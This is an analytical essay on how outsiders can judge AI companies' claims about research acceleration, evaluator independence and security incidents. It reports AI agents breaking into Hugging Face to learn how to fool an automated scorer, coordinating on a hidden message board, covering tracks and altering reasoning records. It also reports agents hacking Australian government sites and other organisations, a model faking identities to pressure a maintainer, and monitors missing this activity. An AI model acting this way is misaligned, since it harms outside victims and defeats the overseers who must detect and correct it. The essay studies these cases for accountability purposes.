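Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, gave a bleaker account at a press briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported it in Fortune three days later. Chan, who is first author on the paper about measuring automation, said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan also said that running models with cyber safeguards off and with too little red-teaming was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did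 not name any.

Both researchers have good contacts. The day before the briefing, they published a paper on automated AI research whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. But Chan was arguing from the year's publicly known security incidents, not from private knowledge of how staff use the models.

The companies' own statements support part of the claim. OpenAI admitted it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test that ended in the Hugging Face break-in. Its later technical report showed that its monitoring had missed the agents' activity. Anthropic said the Claude models that hacked three companies during its tests ran without the monitoring and classifiers that public versions have.

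However, all of these admissions concern tests. A company may have good reason to turn off refusals and filters during a test, to learn what the model could do if somebody bypassed them. It has much less reason to turn off monitoring, which records what the model does without necessarily interfering. The incidents are therefore good evidence that monitoring of some dangerous tests was absent or inadequate, but weaker evidence about everyday work, such as an engineer using an unreleased model to fix a bug.

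Chan's remark about safety testing also does not apply to every model, since Anthropic and OpenAI both describe checks before internal use. But these checks do not replace supervision afterwards, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

Better logs would be of limited help if nobody can interpret them. Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". An examiner should therefore ask how much of the logs humans read, and how often the company checks the AI reviewer's work.

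### Two statements from Google DeepMind

A single company's statements can be hard to reconcile. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some components of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. On 29 November, the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The News International, he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

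The wording of the November statement is less certain than the headlines suggest. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that "recursive self-improvement" is the newspaper's summary, not a quotation from Kavukcuoglu, and that the interview gives no figure for how much the technique helped. Outsiders are therefore comparing a company's formal finding with a journalist's paraphrase.

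Both statements could still be true, because speeding up one part of a job may do little for the whole. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose writing code takes up a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes coding five times as fast. Development as a whole is then only 1.19 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, development would be only 1.25 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

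Faisal reports that in 2025 Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up a key part of Gemini's software by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%. The two figures are consistent if that part accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic. Staff there reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and METR later estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

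AI could also be making a large contribution that doesn't show up in the overall trend. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed to three quarters of its old pace. AI that made research a third faster would then restore the old pace. A chart would show no acceleration, even though a quarter of current progress would depend on AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, which is equally consistent with this explanation and the simpler one that AI had contributed little.

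Timing may explain some of the difference. Google's figures on code end in September, while Kavukcuoglu spoke after the company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI may have helped more with releasing those models quickly than with the research behind them, although Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu also credited it with better quality.

The two audiences also rewarded different messages. Google reached its October finding in an assessment of the risks of automated research, where a large speed-up would have been bad news. The interview appeared about a month after worries over AI spending cut roughly half a trillion dollars from Alphabet's market value in one day, so investors wanted to hear that the spending was paying off. Both statements may be true, but these incentives are a reason not to rely on adjectives like "significant" and "major".

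*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how much such wording can hide. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. "No significant acceleration" could similarly mean almost no acceleration, or an amount just below what Google counts as significant.

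The most likely reading is that AI was doing a lot of the work at Google DeepMind by the autumn but had not clearly changed the overall pace. An outsider would need Kavukcuoglu's exact words, Google's threshold for "significant", and several kinds of data to check this. Most of the measures below come from Chan and colleagues.

- **Dated capability scores for every internal model, up to November.** These would show whether progress sped up after the October report. Two months is a short time in which to detect a change, so the scores from early 2027 would matter as well.
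- **The computing needed to reach a fixed score, year by year.** Decrypt reported that Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment. If AI is improving the research itself, the computing needed for the same result should fall faster than it used to.
- **The division of computing between training, experiments and running AI agents.** Kavukcuoglu said on a podcast in November that agents controlled only a slice of the computing for the next Gemini generation, by Faisal's account. The size of that slice, and how it has changed, would say much more.
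- **Researcher numbers and the split of spending between staff and computing.** A lab that hires many more people may progress faster without any help from AI.
- **Records of how researchers spend their time.** These would show whether AI has freed them for new ideas, or whether they now spend the saved hours correcting its work.
- **Controlled comparisons of the same research tasks with and without AI.** These are expensive, but they come closest to showing what would have happened without the AI.

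Outsiders can already estimate some of this. Chan and colleagues think third parties could start with headcount and the distribution of computing, using public sources. They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. They also warn against relying on any single measure. For example, if AI agents use more computing, they might be doing more research or wasting more computing.

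All of this data might narrow the disagreement but not end it. For its study of Anthropic, METR had internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, as well as about fifteen interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

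## Reading an outside evaluation when the evidence is confidential

METR's team saw far more of Anthropic's internal data than the public can, and published conclusions that rest largely on evidence it could not describe. Nobody outside can repeat that analysis, but readers can often find out the terms the evaluator worked under and use them to judge how much to trust its conclusions.

### Seven questions about the terms

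A reader who cannot see the evidence can ask who chose the evaluator, who paid, and what the company gave the evaluator access to. The reader can also ask who could redact the report, whether the evaluator disclosed the redactions, whether it could publish without approval, and whether the company could withdraw without announcing it.

A company that chooses its own evaluator may pick one it expects to be gentle. Anthropic has repeatedly chosen METR, but METR has still been critical. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because better evidence had come out since the model's release. A reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would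 miss most of the review.

Outside evaluators get very different kinds of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. METR's staff had eleven weeks with company data for the assessment METR published two weeks after that review.

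METR is funded by donations and takes no fees for its evaluations, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Companies do give it model access and free tokens, the units in which they bill for using a model. METR could probably manage without the free tokens, since its *Updates* mention commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on the companies for access to their unreleased models, which nobody else can provide.

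Redactions do less harm when the evaluator can describe what is missing. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a forum comment: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none had affected the conclusions. An absence of redactions can mislead readers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had left out of the report. METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

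The last two questions matter because they determine which reports exist. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing, even though the reviewers called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic deserves credit for that, but readers never see a review that a company has vetoed.

The table applies the questions to that review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

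| Question | Frontier Risk Report (May) | Misalignment review (October) | Acceleration assessment (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | METR ran the pilot, and four companies joined | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What did the company open? | Its best internal models, and data on their use and monitoring | Its internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but not unrestricted access |
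| Who paid? | METR's donors | METR's donors | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free tokens |
| Who could redact? | Each company, its own non-public information | Anthropic, any part | Anthropic, any non-public information |
| Which redactions did METR declare? | Those it judged highly relevant | There were none | All that were important to its conclusions |
| Could the company pull out unannounced? | Yes, until it approved information for release | In effect, by using its veto | Hardly, after it announced METR's access in October |
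| Could METR publish without approval? | Yes | No | Yes, for its main conclusions |

### Four companies in one report

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

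Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working out what to do. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public information METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but none could veto it. METR had needed their approval under some earlier arrangements.

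Other terms were weaker. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without anyone announcing it. Readers see four participants and cannot know whether a fifth joined and left. If companies with worrying results are more likely to leave, the ones that stay will look better than the industry as a whole. Companies also removed a number of supporting details, and METR did not mention these redactions in the text because it did not consider the details highly relevant to its conclusions.

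METR left out some unflattering claims too, when it could not solidly defend them and they had little bearing on the main question. Careful authors drop weak claims, but METR said its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement calls, so it may have been more likely to keep a weak claim that flattered a company. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. As a result, readers learn little about whether one of the four was much worse than the rest, which is probably what a regulator would most like to know.

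METR disclosed all of this itself and wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. These disclosures help a reader decide which findings to trust. Most of the pressures favoured the companies, so the unwelcome finding that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment is more credible than the reassuring finding that they could not make it robust.

### What evaluators' staff can say in public

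Journalists and legislators often ask evaluators for comment, but METR's rules allow its staff to say little. In a February 2026 account of its confidentiality measures, METR described six levels of sensitivity. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, when METR is testing it and which company made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New staff practise on mock questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

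The most important rule for outside readers to know is that METR's staff must not comment on companies on the basis of non-public information. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying that a company has nothing close to some capability, or that no company has anything close to it. METR also warns them against confirming that they don't have access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they can access. Even a forecast on a public prediction market could reveal confidential information.

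Confidentiality rules make sense, since companies would share very little with an evaluator whose staff gossiped. But the rules also prevent the best-informed people outside a company from correcting a false rumour. Suppose a journalist reports that a company has secretly automated most of its research, and three people at METR know from confidential data that it hasn't. None of them can tell the journalist, and readers would be wrong to take their silence as confirmation.

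Readers should also be careful with public statements by METR's staff, because METR restricts information internally and even a prominent researcher there may never have seen the data in question. In November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Cotra based this on a reading of METR's public report and Anthropic's policy, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Readers can check that reasoning themselves, but they should not treat it as a hint about the redacted evidence. What experts know privately may still affect which public facts they emphasise, and a confidentiality policy can do little about that.

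### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on both stages of training, staff surveys, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". It hoped to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know.

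METR's assessment, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The index gave an estimate of 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8), but METR was less certain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The index's confidence interval mainly reflects how closely the scores follow a trend. METR also had to consider whether the earlier period had been unusually slow and whether the scores were a good measure, because Anthropic's models are reaching the top of many benchmarks.

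Secondary accounts do not always distinguish these numbers. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, presents 1.3 to 3 as the factor by which the pace might increase further. Bot Mutiny's fuller summary gives that range for the acceleration that had already happened.

METR credited AI with perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life", suggesting that it might soon.

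Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish a table of the important evidence it had seen but could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability the company gets from the same computing by using better methods). METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

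The redactions affect some conclusions much more than others. The index scores are on a public chart, so outsiders can fit their own trend lines, and several have. They cannot run a similar check on the 80% figure. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is the finding that matters most for the coming year, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

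Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but informative evidence can also lower an estimate or make people less sure of it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A reader can't tell whether that material raised METR's estimate, lowered it or narrowed the range.

There are better reasons to trust METR's good faith. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected much acceleration, so the conclusion went against its expectations. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. The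 public might never have heard of this check if the terms had let Anthropic back out quietly.

METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Its staff may feel more strongly about this than the wording suggests.

Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish the headline finding is weak evidence that the finding is true. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had clearly preferred a less alarming result, but Chan and Huamani point out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Investors may well like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast as before.

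### One risk report in two versions

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which allows a rare comparison between what a company tells the public and what it tells an evaluator. In the public version, covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems.

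In both versions, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research below a factor of two. It disclosed only in the private version that its estimate was just below two and that the true factor might be higher. Brinsa adds that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which supports the public wording.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". It is hard to disagree, since a reader of the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3. The public statement was still probably true, and METR's later figures allow a rough check. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the rate to

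1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

times the old one. Using 1.3 and 3 in place of 1.9 gives 1.24 and 2.6. The calculation is rough because the speed of research and the rate at which models improve are not quite the same thing. Even so, "less than two" comes out as the best guess with a substantial chance of being wrong, and Anthropic told only METR about that chance.

An examiner could reasonably ask any evaluator that has read both the public and private versions of a report whether the private one would change a careful reader's mind. The evaluator can answer yes or no without revealing the confidential material, if its contract permits. METR had secured a similar right for its two November reports, which allowed it to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

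### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

In November a committee of eleven British MPs tried to get the evidence itself. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists gaps in how the UK regulates AI, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the need for independent verification of safety claims. Nine days later the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. According to Faisal, Byrne asked the company to hand over the unredacted report by 4 December or explain each redaction.

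Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White gave a single explanation for all the redactions, that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White acknowledged the main drawback: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The company was still assessing this trade-off.

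Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. METR's report describes AI development speeding up, and many people, including Anthropic's chief executive, think it is already too fast. If the redacted passages reveal which training methods work best or where the next bottleneck lies, publishing them would help competitors move even faster. Even a number alone could help, because a company that learns how well a rival's approach has worked can better judge where to invest.

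Cotra had argued the opposite in September, that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could form their own views on hard scientific questions. Publication would also make it easier to tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. And it is the main way AI companies learn from one another about safety, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward.

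Both arguments depend on competitors reading what evaluators publish. Cotra wants competitors to learn how to monitor and align their models, while Anthropic does not want them to learn how to build better ones. An evaluator can often separate these two kinds of information. A description of how a company monitors its agents mostly helps other companies with safety, while an estimate of algorithmic progress mostly helps them compete. Judging by METR's list, much of the redacted material concerned progress and bottlenecks, where Anthropic's argument is strongest.

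The argument is much weaker as a reason to withhold the material from everyone. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could show it to the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and accused the company of reinforcing concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

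Anthropic could object that every additional copy increases the risk of a leak. Even METR, which uses codenames and tightly controlled computers, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key giving access to public models, and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. A committee of MPs has less practice at keeping this sort of secret. Letting a few members read the report under supervision, without taking copies away, would remove most of the risk.

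The MPs probably could not determine how fast AI is progressing at Anthropic, because the data left even METR and the company's own researchers uncertain. They could more easily check whether the redacted passages would help a competitor or whether some are just embarrassing. At present, an outsider has to take Anthropic's word for this or infer it from what METR was able to publish.

So far Byrne has only made requests. Commons committees can order people to produce documents, but they have little practical means of enforcing such an order against an American company. Congress has stronger powers, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. By 5 December, six days before the new deadline, no reply to Byrne's second letter had been made public.

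### What government institutes publish and withhold

The UK's AISI and the US CAISI are government evaluators, funded by taxpayers rather than AI companies. They still depend on those companies for access to unreleased models, and the public sees only part of what they find.

In late 2024 the two institutes released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI also publishes research papers and its trends report, which draws on tests of many models. CAISI has published detailed evaluations of Chinese models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek's. Those tests need no company's permission and involve no American developer's secrets, so an outsider may find more official detail about a Chinese model than about an unreleased American one.

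Some results reach the public through the developer instead. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Outsiders cannot tell how many other results have gone only to the developer.

Official statements can also give a misleading impression of how much the institutes test. *USA: Anthropic* (Reed and Elmore, 2026) is a written exchange in Parliament about the government's response to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked whether ministers had raised the pause with the United States. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office on 3 December, said that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their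 deployment". He did not name any of those models or say whether AISI had tested the one Anthropic was holding back.

Three months earlier, Ruberry (2026) had reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, although a reader would probably conclude that the institute tests every leading model before its release. If AISI has published nothing about a model, it may have found nothing worrying, reported its findings only to the company, or never had access to the model.

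## Finding out about security incidents

Outsiders sometimes learn about security incidents more easily than about other hidden events at an AI company, because an incident can harm someone who then has a reason to speak. How likely this is depends on whether the incident is an intrusion or an agent incident. In an intrusion, people or outside systems get into the company's systems or take its information. In an agent incident, the company's own AI acts outside its limits.

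The company is usually the main victim of an intrusion and may be the only party that knows it happened. In an agent incident, the company is responsible, and any victim may be a stranger who cannot tell where the attack came from. The same event can be an intrusion for one company and an agent incident for another, as with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. The company had detected the intruder itself, with AI-assisted monitoring, and had told law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model the agent ran on. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Neither was right, since the agents mostly ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

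The dates on OpenAI's side come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call responders advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI |
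| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down | OpenAI |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Both companies |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and contained an intrusion | Hugging Face |
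| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began, seven days after it ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) gives the delay as five days, counting from when Hugging Face contained the intrusion. That is consistent with the other intervals if Hugging Face contained it on 15 July, but Hugging Face said in its announcement only that it had responded "earlier this week".

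The alert on 19 July concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's network, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. During the investigation, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them in its own response to the incident. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might eventually have identified the source by itself.

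OpenAI released its account in stages. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named one released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described another as "an even more capable pre-release model". It said its own security team had discovered the activity, but did not mention the alerts in June and early July. A week later it said that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack and a few more accounts in other tests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted that update with the 23-page account Hugging Face had just published. At that point nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly when the company had realised that its models were responsible.

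OpenAI answered on 26 August in a 37-page report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. Three researchers had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the raw reasoning. They wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

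METR and Redwood's access led to a substantial correction. In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have established the purpose of the attack from its own logs, which recorded only what the agents did on its systems.

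However, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked the researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the 27 June decision to let the test continue and OpenAI's later response. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped the agents earlier. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are plausible, but an outsider would need the internal messages to check the first and a rerun of the monitoring on the old logs to check the second. Forlini also noted the omission of the instructions that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents.

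### Victims who do not notice

Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to catch and investigate the attack. It used AI to sift its security alerts and had enough hardware to run a large model itself. It needed that model because the commercial ones it tried first refused to analyse the attack logs. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A smaller organisation might have missed the attack, or noticed it but been unable to investigate further.

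Anthropic's incidents show how easily victims can miss an attack. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the victims before publishing, and neither had noticed. Anthropic and the contractor that ran the test environment had missed the incidents too. In one of them, a model uploaded malicious code to a public software registry. The registry's security systems automatically removed the code after about an hour, but nobody traced it to Anthropic.

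*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues, much as Holz did, that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is true of Anthropic, which could have kept quiet with little risk of discovery. If OpenAI had kept quiet, it would have hidden only that its models were responsible, and perhaps not for long. Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement, which shows that one company's disclosure can lead another to find incidents nobody had noticed.

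A company can disclose only the incidents it has found, and it can take a long time to tell the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs an Australian case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. On 19 June an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least four weeks after recording it.

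The warning went to an email address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September. OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. On 2 October it disclosed that its agents had hacked another Australian agency, as ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported. Four days later OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded at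 the hearing that it had handled the incident badly.

The detailed record of who knew what is public because a senator asked for the documents and a minister tabled them in parliament on 23 November. A private business that had suffered the same breach might have fixed the flaw and accepted an apology without telling anyone.

Outside researchers sometimes find agent incidents that neither the victim nor the company has announced. In *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, Moon (2026) credits researchers as well as the prime minister with revealing further OpenAI incidents that month. Researchers are most likely to find an incident when the agent leaves something on the public internet, such as a file or a strange series of messages. They can't find one if the agent gets into a private system and leaves no public trace.

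Agent incidents are hardest to discover when they stay within the company's own network, because they have no outside victim. The public will hear of one only if the company notices it and chooses to publish, or if an employee talks. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Anthropic in August how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. The company's reply did not answer that question, according to a follow-up letter from his office (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Reporting laws could make some of these incidents public, but a bill described in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* would exempt structured testing, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

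### How intrusions become public

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The public learned of the theft more than a year later, when Cade Metz reported it in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (The New York Times, July 2024), citing two people familiar with the incident.

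OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and believed he was a private individual without links to a foreign government. This may have been a fair judgement, but nobody outside the company could question it until the story came out about 15 months later. Every employee had a reason to keep the hack confidential, and the story might never have come out if the executives had told only a small security team.

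Outsiders sometimes learn of a security incident because an intruder discloses it. In April 2026 a member of a private online group told Bloomberg that the group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview and had been using it regularly. The source supplied screenshots and gave a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group had reportedly used the credentials of someone who worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The demonstration was good evidence that the group had access, but it could not show whether anyone else had got in the same way without disclosing it.

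Cathedral, a security startup founded by a former member of the US Department of Government Efficiency, also wanted people to know what it had done. In October 2026 it told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems. The main facts appear in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Washington Post's reading of Cathedral's draft findings. The agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales, and reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced AI models.

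Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said the researchers had not touched model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

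The two companies disagree about what this means. Cathedral said there was a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the national-security implications, broken some rules of the bug-bounty programme (which invites outsiders to look for flaws) and not fully disclosed what it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

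Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, so a dramatic finding is good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. His assessment supports Cathedral's claim that the weakness was real, but he was judging a report by one of the parties and could not establish what the agents had done once inside. Doing so would require Anthropic's logs, and probably Cathedral's too.

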